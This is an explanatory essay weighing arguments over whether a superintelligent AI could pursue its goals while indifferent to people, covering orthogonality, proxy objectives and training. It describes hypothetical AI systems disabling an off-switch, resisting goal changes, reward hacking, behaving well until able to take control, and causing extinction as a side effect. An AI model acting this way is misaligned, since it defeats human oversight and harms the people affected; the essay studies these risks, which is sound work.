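# Superintelligent AI and indifference to human interests: the arguments on both sides

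## What superintelligence, goals and indifference to people mean

Since at least the late 1950s, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have worried that people might build machines far more capable than themselves and then be unable to control them. One version of the worry is that a machine could harm people out of indifference rather than hatred. It would pursue some goal very effectively, people would get in the way or depend on something it could use, and nothing in the goal would count as a reason to hold back. The Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice" that human survival takes scarce resources and that an AI might have other uses for them. Other researchers think this picture is confused, or that its conclusion does not follow. Both camps use the same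 few terms, and much of their disagreement comes from understanding those terms differently.

### The vocabulary

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name. It covers any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", in the wording that Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reproduce. The definition concerns performance only. Bostrom adds that it takes no position on whether such a mind would have conscious experience, since his subject is what a superintelligence would cause. The words "virtually all domains" matter too. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had already ruled out Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it was good at one thing. He also ruled out corporations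 and the scientific community, which do many things worse than a single person does. (Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".)

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He kept the definition deliberately narrow because he wanted to work out what powerful systems would do, and a system that is far from reasonable or decent can still have a large effect on the world. Several critics think this narrow definition is where the argument goes wrong.

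An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions that score highest on some objective. A car's route planner, for example, compares routes to the driver's destination and returns the quickest. When traffic is uncertain, it can compare average times. If a motorway takes 20 minutes nine times in ten and 60 minutes the tenth time, its expected time is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 minutes, so the planner chooses a back road that reliably takes 23. The general rule is to maximise expected utility, where utility is the number the objective assigns to an outcome. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) describes this as the "standard model" of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it. He also stresses that nothing in the model requires a machine to develop purposes of its own.

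A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with something else. Bostrom gives the example of filling out a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to do it, but most people have reason to, because the trouble from not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

People often cannot measure what they want, so they measure a stand-in, called a proxy objective. Schools want pupils to understand the subject, but they measure exam results, and teachers under pressure then teach to the test. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that an indicator becomes less reliable the more people use it as a target. In the notes to a podcast, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, relays a software example from Russell. YouTube's recommendation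 algorithm had viewing time as its objective, and it reportedly nudged users towards extreme political views because that kept them watching. When an AI system scores well on a training or test objective in a way its designers did not want, researchers call it reward hacking.

A misaligned system is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended or that people would endorse. The roboticist Dorsa Sadigh gave a mundane example to Quanta Magazine (2020), saying that in San Francisco she often got stuck behind a self-driving car that had stalled to avoid touching a moving object, such as a plastic bag in the wind. The programmers did want the car to avoid moving objects, but their list of the other things they wanted was incomplete, as such lists usually are.

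### Midas, the ultraintelligent machine and the paperclips

In the Greek myth, King Midas valued wealth and wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food and family turned to gold too. Russell uses the name "King Midas problem" for the modern version, in which a machine is given the wrong objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, he described to Conn (2016) a machine that pursues its objective brilliantly and destroys mankind because the objective was wrong.

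Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had made the point decades earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener was worried partly that if a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may not find out in time that they need to intervene, so they had better be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

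Russell (2014) argues in *Of myths and moonshine* that when a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* less than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. A small omission from the objective can therefore do great harm. Suppose a factory planner can adjust twenty variables, its objective includes only three, and the cleanliness of the river is among the other seventeen. If fouling the river raises output by a hundredth of one per cent, the planner will foul it, however bad the damage, because its objective does not count that damage. A weak planner might never discover that fouling the river raises output, but a strong one would, which is why people who worry about the problem expect it to grow with capability.

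Russell's remedy is to leave the machine uncertain about the objective, so that it treats what people ask for as evidence of what they want. He told Conn that such a robot would have asked Midas whether he really meant to include his food, drink and relatives. He and his colleagues showed in a simple mathematical game that a robot with a fixed objective disables its off-switch, while one that is unsure of the objective has a reason to leave the switch alone, because a person reaching for it is a sign that the plan was bad.

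The idea of a machine that completely surpasses its makers owes most to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that handing science and technology over to machines might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. Six years later he set out the argument that is now widely quoted. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell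 us how to keep it under control".

A piece in Gizmodo points out that writers who quote the passage usually drop this proviso. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The docility clause is therefore a condition he attached to something he thought people needed. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes Good's forecast, which proved wrong, that the machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century.

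Good did not say what goals a machine that was not docile might have. The standard example, which Bostrom gave in 2003, is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal, and it turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The team that designed its goal system meant well but made a big mistake.

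Bostrom chose paperclips as an example of a "completely arbitrary" goal, in a list of warnings against assuming that artificial minds must resemble human ones. Evolution gave people, and would presumably give aliens, some interest in food, injury, offspring and reputation. Bostrom later wrote that an artificial mind need not care about any of those. He then set out the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The thought experiment was meant to help readers imagine a highly intelligent machine with an arbitrary goal, and to show that such a machine could do people great harm without any ill will towards them. It is not an estimate of how likely anyone is to build one. Critics reply that a machine which behaved this way would hardly count as intelligent.

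### How developers train a language model

Developers shape current AI through training, rather than by giving it a goal that it adopts exactly as stated, as in the Midas and paperclip stories. A language model, the basis of today's chatbots and agents, starts as a large neural network with no useful abilities. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training procedure compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the right token slightly more likely next time. *RLP* (2025) describes this as the standard objective for the first stage of training, and says it teaches the model patterns of grammar, meaning and use that carry over to many other tasks. Developers can then tune the model to follow instructions by training it on labelled examples, which number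 from thousands to millions according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026).

The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more common. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) writes this as maximising the expected value of *r*(*o*), where *o* is the model's output and *r* is the reward it earns. The reward can come from human judgement, in which case people compare answers and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, with its prediction serving as the score. It can also come from an automatic check against a reference answer, which works better for mathematics than for advice. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu and Qian, 2025) credits these methods with marked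 gains in reasoning, following instructions and grasping what users intend.

Both sorts of reward are proxy objectives. A model of human preferences captures what people approve of when they compare answers, which may differ from what is true or good for them, and an automatic check can pass a right answer that the model reached by a trick. The trained model may also end up pursuing something other than the reward, because developers use the reward to train the network but don't write it in as an instruction. The network retains tendencies that earned reward in the situations it met during training, and developers have to test how those tendencies carry over to new ones. Anthropic acknowledges this in a January 2026 document describing the character it hopes its Claude models will have. The company calls its training methods "imperfect and imprecise", expects that parts of Claude's conduct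 will not fit the description, and treats "Claude" as one character among many that the underlying network can represent.

So the Midas story fits today's systems only loosely. A reward that leaves out something developers want is like Midas's mistaken wish, but a language model could also come out of training with tendencies that match neither the reward nor what its developers intended.

### Misunderstanding, indifference and too little care

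In public debate, people tend to conflate three different failures. In what follows, a system "cares" about people if their interests carry some weight in what it pursues, whether or not it has feelings.

A system may misunderstand what people want. Conn imagines a family asking a household robot for a high-protein dinner. The house has no meat, so the robot cooks the cat, because it does not understand that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. This is a failure of competence, which more intelligence ought to fix.

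A system may also understand what people want and not care. A telephone fraudster knows that his victim wants to keep her savings, and that knowledge makes him more dangerous. Bostrom's paperclip maker is best read as a system of this kind. It could explain exactly what its designers meant to ask for and still carry on making paperclips, because its goal is to make paperclips, not to satisfy its designers. Making such a system more intelligent would not obviously make it care. Similarly, when a chatbot explains human wishes correctly, that is evidence that it understands them, but it could still be indifferent to them.

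The remaining possibility is that a system cares about people, but too little for their interests to prevail, much as many motorists would rather not run over hedgehogs but still don't slow down for them. Whether a little care benefits people depends on how the system trades off its goals. Suppose it divides a stock of resources *R* between a project of its own, with weight 999, and human welfare, with weight 1. If value rises in direct proportion to resources, the best division gives people nothing, because the system values each unit spent on its project 999 times as much. Now suppose that each further unit adds less than the one before, so that the system maximises 999 ln(*p*) + ln(*h*), where *p* is the project's portion, *h* is the human portion, and the two add up to *R*. Then people get *R*/1000, which might be ample if *R* is large enough. In a 2003 discussion of how a friendly superintelligence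 should distribute its benefits, Bostrom remarked that if it could bestow vast benefits, "even a tiny share" would guarantee someone a very long and very good life. That remark offers no assurance that an unfriendly superintelligence would leave people anything.

Deliberate misuse is a different danger, in which the system does what its user wants and the user wants something bad. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 treats misuse as one of three separate categories. The two dangers overlap somewhat. Bostrom says one way of failing to give a superintelligence goals that are good for humanity is for its builders to make it serve only themselves. Russell imagines a "Dr. Evil" who sets out to take over the world but deploys a badly designed system and destroys the world instead. Still, a perfectly obedient machine would remove the problem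 of indifference but not the problem of misuse.

People who worry about indifference argue that a system could be far more capable than humans, understand what they want, and still harm or kill them while pursuing goals that give human interests too little weight. Critics argue that a machine that could make such a mistake should not be called superintelligent, or that building one would not lead to catastrophe.

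## The case that a capable optimiser need not care about people

The case for the fear begins with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. If this is right, we can't assume that a superintelligence would want something sensible just because it is clever, but that doesn't show that anyone is in danger. The case depends mostly on two further claims that are harder to establish. The first is that strong optimisation damages whatever its objective leaves out, and the second is that today's training methods are likely to produce systems whose goals leave people out.

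### Which minds are possible

Bostrom thinks people misjudge artificial minds because they picture them as variations on human ones. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had utterly different personalities, but someone looking at their brains side by side might not be able to tell them apart. Bostrom takes another example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Old science-fiction magazines sometimes had covers on which a bug-eyed monster carried off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently treated her attractiveness as a fact about her, without considering what a giant insect would find attractive. Someone who expects a clever machine to get bored of counting grains of sand may be making the same mistake, by treating boredom as a feature of the task rather than of human minds.

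Intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense is useful for pursuing any goal. A navigation app that can find the quickest route to a hospital can also find a burglar the quickest route out of town. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents an agent that could exist. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

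Bostrom's thesis gets some support from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact without gaining a new goal. But many philosophers think he was wrong, and Bostrom doesn't want the thesis to depend on him. Suppose some beliefs do motivate by themselves, and anyone who really grasps that cruelty is wrong has some motive to avoid it. A machine might still have other desires strong enough to override that motive. It might be extremely intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. Or it might have nothing that corresponds to human beliefs and desires, yet still search very effectively for ways to reach some outcome. To rule out all these possibilities, an opponent would have to show that every sufficiently intelligent mind, however it was built, acquires the right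 beliefs and that the motive they supply always overrides its other desires.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in the richer sense that some philosophers use. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this indifference irrational, and Bostrom accepts that use of the word, but the man could still be a superb planner. He would schedule all his dental surgery for Tuesdays, even though he would regret it when the day came. Bostrom makes a similar point about a machine that cannot recognise moral truths, if there are any. It might lack something that full rationality requires and still be very powerful.

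His Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong thinks the literal thesis is false and defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, and argues that a highly intelligent agent can exist with more or less any other goal. An agent that wants above all to be less efficient will not stay efficient, and it is hard to see how it could have become efficient. An agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to consult, could not function as an intelligent being.

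The argument starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal its designer chooses. No computer could carry out AIXI's calculation, but the thought experiment gives something like AIXI the job of designing a machine that could run in the real world and would pursue the same goal. If it would succeed, such a machine is possible.

Anyone who denies the thesis has to believe that there is some goal *G* which no effective real-world machine could have, and Armstrong lists the consequences. A designer with unlimited intelligence and resources could not build such a machine, and neither could a human society that worked on the problem for a million years with huge resources and every incentive to succeed. Reinforcement learning and evolution could not produce one either. He adds that a wealthy human society could not achieve *G* even if it badly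 wanted to, since the society would itself be an effective system pursuing *G*, and this sounds absurd when *G* is making paperclips.

Armstrong's point about societies proves less than he suggests, however. A society might make paperclips superbly because someone had threatened it, and then its final goal would be to survive. An opponent could accept that people can get very good at making paperclips and still deny that a highly intelligent mind could want them for their own sake. Armstrong does have some evidence about final goals, because people have had such strange ones. Humans include saints, serial killers, foot-fetishists and "instinctive accountants", and he argues that if even one person has ever had some goal, people who could build a human-level AI could give it that goal too. But a critic could reply that odd goals disappear at levels of intelligence no human has reached.

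*Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a case in which aliens credibly offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how many paperclips a plan would yield, or looking for a plan that yielded more. They would still remember to eat, and they would do scientific research if it led to more paperclips later. Another mind could run the same calculations without being paid, because the results determined what it did. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares make the same argument about titanium cubes in *Orthogonality*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A parent who sells titanium cubes to feed a family doesn't give up because the cubes are dull, and neither would a machine whose actions depended only on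 which plan produced the most cubes.

The weak form of the orthogonality thesis, as Arbital defines it, is that an agent that pursues paperclips is possible. The strong form adds that such an agent is no harder to design than one with any other goal that is equally easy to achieve. In particular, it needs no blind spot to stop it from noticing that paperclips are pointless. Such a blind spot might impair its thinking elsewhere and give people an advantage over it.

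The aliens' offer only partly supports the strong form, because it shows that the planning is no harder but not that a mind able to rewrite itself would keep its goal. Arbital answers with a story about Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would foresee the killings. A paperclip maker would likewise refuse to become kind, because kindness would mean fewer paperclips. This argument is convincing if the machine judges a change of goal by its current goal, but people who expect a superintelligence to reconsider its goals deny that it would.

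Even the strong form leaves open what anyone will actually build. Pink paint is no harder to spray on a car than grey, but that doesn't tell you how many cars are pink. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be difficult in practice, whether or not the goal respects people. Armstrong thinks that for designers it is mainly a warning that high intelligence will not guarantee good goals. The thesis also implies that a superintelligence devoted to human welfare is possible, which Arbital gives as one reason the thesis matters.

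Future machines will be built by particular companies using particular methods, and nearly all of those companies would like the result to be good for people. If their efforts mostly work, almost every machine that ever exists could be both intelligent and benevolent, and the orthogonality thesis would still be true. The picture of two axes can therefore mislead, because it suggests that machines' goals will be scattered evenly across the graph, as if chosen at random.

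### What an objective leaves out

Suppose someone builds a capable system whose objective omits people. A small example shows how it would harm them and when it would not. A planner has to divide 100 hectares between computing and crops. It earns 10 points for each hectare of computing, and people need 40 hectares of crops to live.

If the objective has no term for people, the planner uses all 100 hectares for computing and scores 1,000. Each hectare left for crops would lower the score by 10 points. The planner may understand hunger well, but hunger has no effect on the score. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

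Now give people some weight. Each hectare of crops that people need earns *w* points, and crops beyond 40 hectares earn nothing, so with *c* hectares of computing and *f* hectares of food the planner maximises

10*c* + *w* × min(*f*, 40), where *c* + *f* = 100.

If the weight *w* is 9, feeding everyone scores 600 + 360 = 960, which is less than the 1,000 for taking all the land, so the planner takes it all. If *w* is 11, feeding everyone scores 600 + 440 = 1,040, so the planner stops at 60 hectares. At exactly 10 it has no preference. Raising the weight therefore does nothing for people until it passes 10, when they get everything they need. A planner with a weight of 9 cares about people in the sense that it would feed them if it had no better use for the land, but they still starve.

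The threshold of 10 also changes with the planner's technology. If better computers earn 20 points a hectare, taking everything scores 2,000, while feeding people scores 1,200 + 440 = 1,640 with *w* at 11. A weight of 11 no longer protects people, although the planner cares about them as much as before. Better farming lowers the threshold. If computing still earns 10 points a hectare but yields rise tenfold, 4 hectares feed everyone, each of them is worth 10*w* points, and any weight above 1 is enough, though a weight of zero still isn't. Greater capability can therefore help or harm people who have a small weight, depending on whether it makes them easier to look after or makes their land more useful for something else.

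Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the argument with a dialogue between two birds whose species considers a nest correct only if it holds a prime number of stones. One bird argues that any advanced aliens would have so many resources that they would hardly need to care about correct nests to put the right number of stones in their own. The other replies that the aliens would have no preference for correct nests at all, not even a weak one that they refused to act on. An AI that people have trained may differ from those aliens, since its makers are at least trying to give it human concerns.

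Indifference does not always harm people. Suppose the planner gives people no weight, but 500 points satisfy its goal completely. It stops at 50 hectares, which leaves people with 50, or 10 more than they need. There is no conflict because the goal is modest compared with the land available. If the goal took 700 points to satisfy, the planner would take 70 hectares and people would be 10 short. The harmless outcome also depends on the planner having no use for spare land. A planner trying to be as sure as possible of its 500 points might keep spare land in reserve in case its computers broke down. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that very different goals make extra resources useful in this way. In *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to drivers who have different destinations but all need to stop for fuel.

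Developers could solve the problem in the example by setting *w* very high, because the objective there correctly states what people need. But real people need more than crops, and they want much more than they need. A planner with an enormous weight on calories would grow 40 hectares of whatever yields the most calories, and it would have no reason to leave anyone an orchard, a football pitch or a view. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the case for expecting extinction, argues more generally that human values are too complex for people to specify just right, and that a superintelligence with only some of them might trample over the others.

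In an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky traces the complexity of human values to evolution. He asks why people don't have a single built-in aim of passing on their genes, along with the knowledge of how to do it. Such a creature would eat only because it knew that starving would stop it reproducing. It would give up fatty food once it learned that fat had become bad for its reproductive prospects, and it would never have invented condoms or cookies. People instead have many separate drives that no short formula sums up, and Yudkowsky thinks that losing just one of them could ruin everything. *IABIED Book Review*, a survey of the arguments for and against his and Soares's book, quotes his example of a future full of genuine discoveries but with no conscious beings to enjoy them.

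This argument was stronger when it seemed that programmers would have to write human values down. Language models learn a great deal about what people care about from the text they train on, so the difficulty now lies mostly in getting a system to act on what it knows. MIRI largely agrees. It thinks developers are far from being able to ask for the wrong thing and get it, because they have no reliable way to give a system any particular goal.

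### What training is likely to produce

MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction at above 90 per cent if governments do not step in soon. Their argument for so high a figure starts from the fact that developers train modern systems rather than design their inner workings. Training responds only to behaviour, so it cannot directly favour one motive over another when both lead to the same behaviour.

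In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that is trained to paint a barn red and learns to do it. It might now care about red barns, but it might equally like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the owner, and most likely it has a mix of several such preferences. The owner can't tell which from watching it paint. The difference matters once the AI is clever enough to satisfy its preferences in other ways, such as getting approving looks without painting anything.

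*IABIED Book Review* describes a similar, small-scale case from 2022. Researchers trained an AI to play a video game called CoinRun, rewarding it for collecting a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI kept running to the end and rarely got the coin. "Go to the coin" and "go to the end" had produced the same behaviour throughout training, so nothing in training favoured the goal the researchers intended. Varying the coin's position from the start would address this, but developers have to notice an ambiguity to train against it, and the worry is that they will miss some.

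The book's main support for the argument is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, so if selection reliably gave creatures the aim it selected for, people would want above all to spread their genes. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they don't. Squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters. A squirrel could hide nuts as part of a plan to have descendants, but that would take a brain that understood winter, hunger and mating, and squirrels had to survive winters long before they had one. An instinct to hide nuts could evolve much more easily. Human taste has a similar history. Our ancestors had to eat before they could understand nutrition, so they evolved a liking for sweetness, which at the time was a sign of nutritious food. Later, people became clever enough to make sweets, and then sweeteners with no calories.

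For people who fear superintelligence, the important example is the human liking for sweetness. It served people's genes well while they had few options, but intelligence supplied new options that satisfied the liking and did nothing for the genes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sperm and egg banks let people have hundreds of offspring, yet hardly anybody queues to donate. In their informal online poll, about 49 per cent of more than 1,500 respondents turned down the chance to have one of their chromosomes appear in a million children for a dollar. Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer to about 21,700 children, dividing by a person's 46 chromosomes, but a child gets only 23 from each parent, so the true figure is about twice that. They warn against taking the poll too seriously, since the offer came from "a shady superbeing" and the respondents were Yudkowsky's followers.

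They expect gradient descent, the procedure that nudges a network's internal numbers towards better scores, to work in much the same way. They expect it to produce whatever mechanism most easily improves the behaviour, which is often a shallow impulse rather than a considered goal. They think chatbots that flatter their users, even users who are losing touch with reality, acquired such an impulse from training that rewarded users' approval. In their view, a chatbot's friendliness is a balance among many such impulses, and that balance could shift if the system became much more intelligent or gained control over its surroundings. MIRI compares this to training a tiger not to eat you, where the tiger learns what follows from certain actions without coming to share your wish to stay alive.

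The argument so far is that the goals will be unintended, but unintended goals could still be harmless. To get from there to extinction, MIRI argues that most possible goals would be very bad for people. It compares assuming even odds to giving a lottery ticket a 50 per cent chance because it will either win or lose. The comparison is fair against that mistake, but it also treats training as close to a random draw, which it isn't. Training favours goals that make a system behave well towards people across an enormous range of situations, and it seems reasonable to expect that many such goals would involve people somehow. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that involving people isn't enough. A taste for human approval involves people, but an AI might satisfy it best with something that only resembled them. The planner with a weight of 9 also shows that even real concern for people's welfare can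 fail to protect them.

The main objection to the evolution analogy is that AI has developers who watch what they are making. Quintin Pope raises it in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Our ancestors never came across ice cream, so natural selection had no chance to remove a taste for it. Developers can put a model in a situation where it misbehaves and train it to behave differently. Pope adds that evolution worked indirectly, through genes that shape how a brain learns, whereas developers adjust the whole network directly.

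*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* develops the objection by comparing gradient descent to dog breeding instead of wild evolution. Breeders choose their animals' living conditions and the traits they want, as developers choose the training text and the rewards. Starting from wolves, breeders produced animals with lower levels of stress hormones and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many modern breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. Gradient descent ought to do better, because breeders have to wait for chance variations and developers don't. A language model can also represent an idea such as human welfare, which nobody could breed into a dog's genes. The essay concedes that a model that represents the idea may not act on it. It also imagines superintelligent dogs who keep the trait breeders selected for but replace humanity with ideal owners, who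 love them and play with them more than people ever did.

MIRI replies that developers can correct only the faults they see. A system that wanted to take control might behave well until it could succeed, so good conduct in tests would reveal little about what it would do with a real opportunity, and developers might get only one chance to find out. If so, this seriously limits what breeders can do. But the argument assumes that the system has the unwanted goal and can hide it well enough before developers have trained it away. The essay on breeding suggests checking a system's goals repeatedly as its abilities grow, so that it is fairly trustworthy by the time it could deceive anyone.

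People worry about a superintelligence that outgrows the developers who deliberately shaped it, but neither analogy covers that case, and history offers no example of it. Human intelligence rose enormously through evolution without anyone supervising the process, and dogs never became cleverer than the people who bred them. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* concludes that people should stop relying on the analogy with evolution, because they can now observe directly how trained AIs behave in unfamiliar situations, and even poor evidence of that kind is better than a comparison with natural selection. That seems right for systems near today's level, but predictions about much more capable ones also require extrapolating far from the direct evidence.

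The remaining disagreement is largely about confidence. The philosopher Will MacAskill, in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, between 1 and 40 per cent, and he has put his own estimate towards the lower end. He accepts that present safety work might be insufficient, but he doesn't see how anyone could be sure of it, since developers may also get help from AIs about as capable as people and may find ways to gain more time. The evolution analogy gives good reason to expect some goals that nobody intended. But an estimate above 90 per cent also depends on how often developers would miss those goals and how often the missed ones would give people too little weight, and the analogy doesn't show either.

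## The reply that a system this foolish would not be superintelligent

Many people's first reaction to the paperclip story is that the machine is too foolish to be superintelligent. It can outwit every government on earth, yet it hasn't worked out that the people who asked for paperclips did not want to be turned into them. The psychologist Steven Pinker developed this reaction into an argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He argued that working out what a speaker means and balancing one goal against others are part of intelligence, so engineers could not build a superintelligence that lacked these abilities. In September, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stood by his claim that most AI doom scenarios are "preposterous", and the paperclip maker was the first he named.

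A better argument than the jibe about idiocy is that the machine's plan requires it to understand people. To take over the world's steel supply, the paperclip maker would have to bargain with suppliers, predict what regulators will do and persuade engineers to build things without telling them why. If it understands what people want and mean well enough to do all that, it also understands what they meant by its own instructions. Any clerk who receives an order for paperclips knows that the customer wants a few boxes and does not want to be killed in the process. The story therefore requires a machine that understands people extremely well except when they give it its job. In 2012 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy named this puzzle the "singularity paradox", because people fear that superintelligent machines will be too stupid to have common sense.

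The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made this complaint before Pinker did. He had proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that a network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones might also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face, so a superintelligence that wanted whatever the network accepted might fill the galaxy with microscopic smileys. Hibbard replied in 2006 that Yudkowsky had imagined an AI clever enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard added that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do.

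Hibbard was probably right that a superintelligent AI could tell a human smile from a smiley. Yudkowsky first answered that even a million training pictures might not rule out every smiley that an AI could design. His second answer is stronger, because it applies even to a machine that recognizes human smiles perfectly. Such a machine would fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed, because it would still be detecting smiles, which are only a proxy for a good life. Adding voices and body language makes happiness harder to fake, though an AI might still find it easier to make people act happy than to make them happy.

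### The nanny and the dopamine drip

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher then at Wells College, tried to show that such stories are incoherent as well as silly. His main example came from the *New Yorker*, where Gary Marcus had imagined an all-powerful computer that is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical popularly associated with pleasure. MIRI had published a similar scenario in which a superintelligence rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore (2014) points out in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously suggested this.

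Loosemore asks what happens when the programmers object. They tell the machine that a design error can make its reasoning go wrong, and that the drip plan is a clear example. The story continues only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore thinks an intelligent machine could not say this, because it would know how fallible it is. It would know that abstract concepts have blurry edges, that new information overturns old conclusions, and that its probabilities contain errors. It would also know that it often has to cut a search short, and might have reached a different conclusion if it had stopped a little later. A machine that knows all this and still treats its conclusion as beyond question is following what he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and he doesn't believe any coherent mind could tolerate the contradiction.

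The most persuasive step comes in a longer version of the paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. Loosemore argues there that a machine that ignores overwhelming evidence about the drip has probably been doing the same thing throughout its development. It would have clung to bad theories in physics and misjudged its opponents, and it would never have become clever enough to overpower anyone.

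Defenders of the scenarios often accuse critics of expecting machines to share human values. Loosemore says this misses his point, since he accuses the nanny of inconsistency, not cruelty. If the nanny has made an error of reasoning, his argument looks sound.

### The genie knows, but doesn't care

Rob Bensinger of MIRI summed up the best-known answer to Loosemore in the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care." A superintelligent genie would understand a wish better than the person who made it, and could predict that person's horror at the result, but what it does with this knowledge depends on its goal. When the programmers tell the nanny that there has been a mistake, it can agree that they made one by writing "dopamine" when they meant something better. The nanny itself has made no mistake, because its goal is high dopamine and the drip will deliver that.

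A participant in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum discussion of Loosemore's paper, suggested "goal infallibility" as a better name for what Loosemore describes. The nanny can treat all its beliefs as uncertain, including those about how best to raise dopamine, but nothing it learns counts as evidence that it should have a different goal.

Suppose the drip produces 100 units of dopamine and a good ordinary life produces 70. The programmers' protests convince the machine that there is a 99 per cent chance they never meant dopamine. If its goal is dopamine, it still compares 100 with 70 and orders the drips, because its belief about what the programmers meant, though correct, doesn't enter the calculation.

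Now take a machine whose goal is to do what the programmers meant, and let *p* be the probability that they meant something the drip would destroy. It scores the drip at 100 if they did mean dopamine and at −1,000 if they didn't, while the good life scores 70 either way. The expected score of the drip is

100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*,

which is higher than 70 only when *p* is below about 0.027. With even a 3 per cent suspicion that it has misread the programmers, this machine drops the plan. If it went ahead at 99 per cent, Loosemore would be right to call it defective, and it would presumably bungle other things too. His charge doesn't touch the machine that wants dopamine, which has made no error by its own standard.

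Pinker, Hibbard and Loosemore therefore have a good answer to misunderstanding, one of the three failures. The robot that cooked the family cat should improve as it gets cleverer, provided it wants to please the family. But their argument does not rule out indifference, or a system that cares too little, such as the farm planner with a weight of 9, which could understand hunger perfectly and still take the land.

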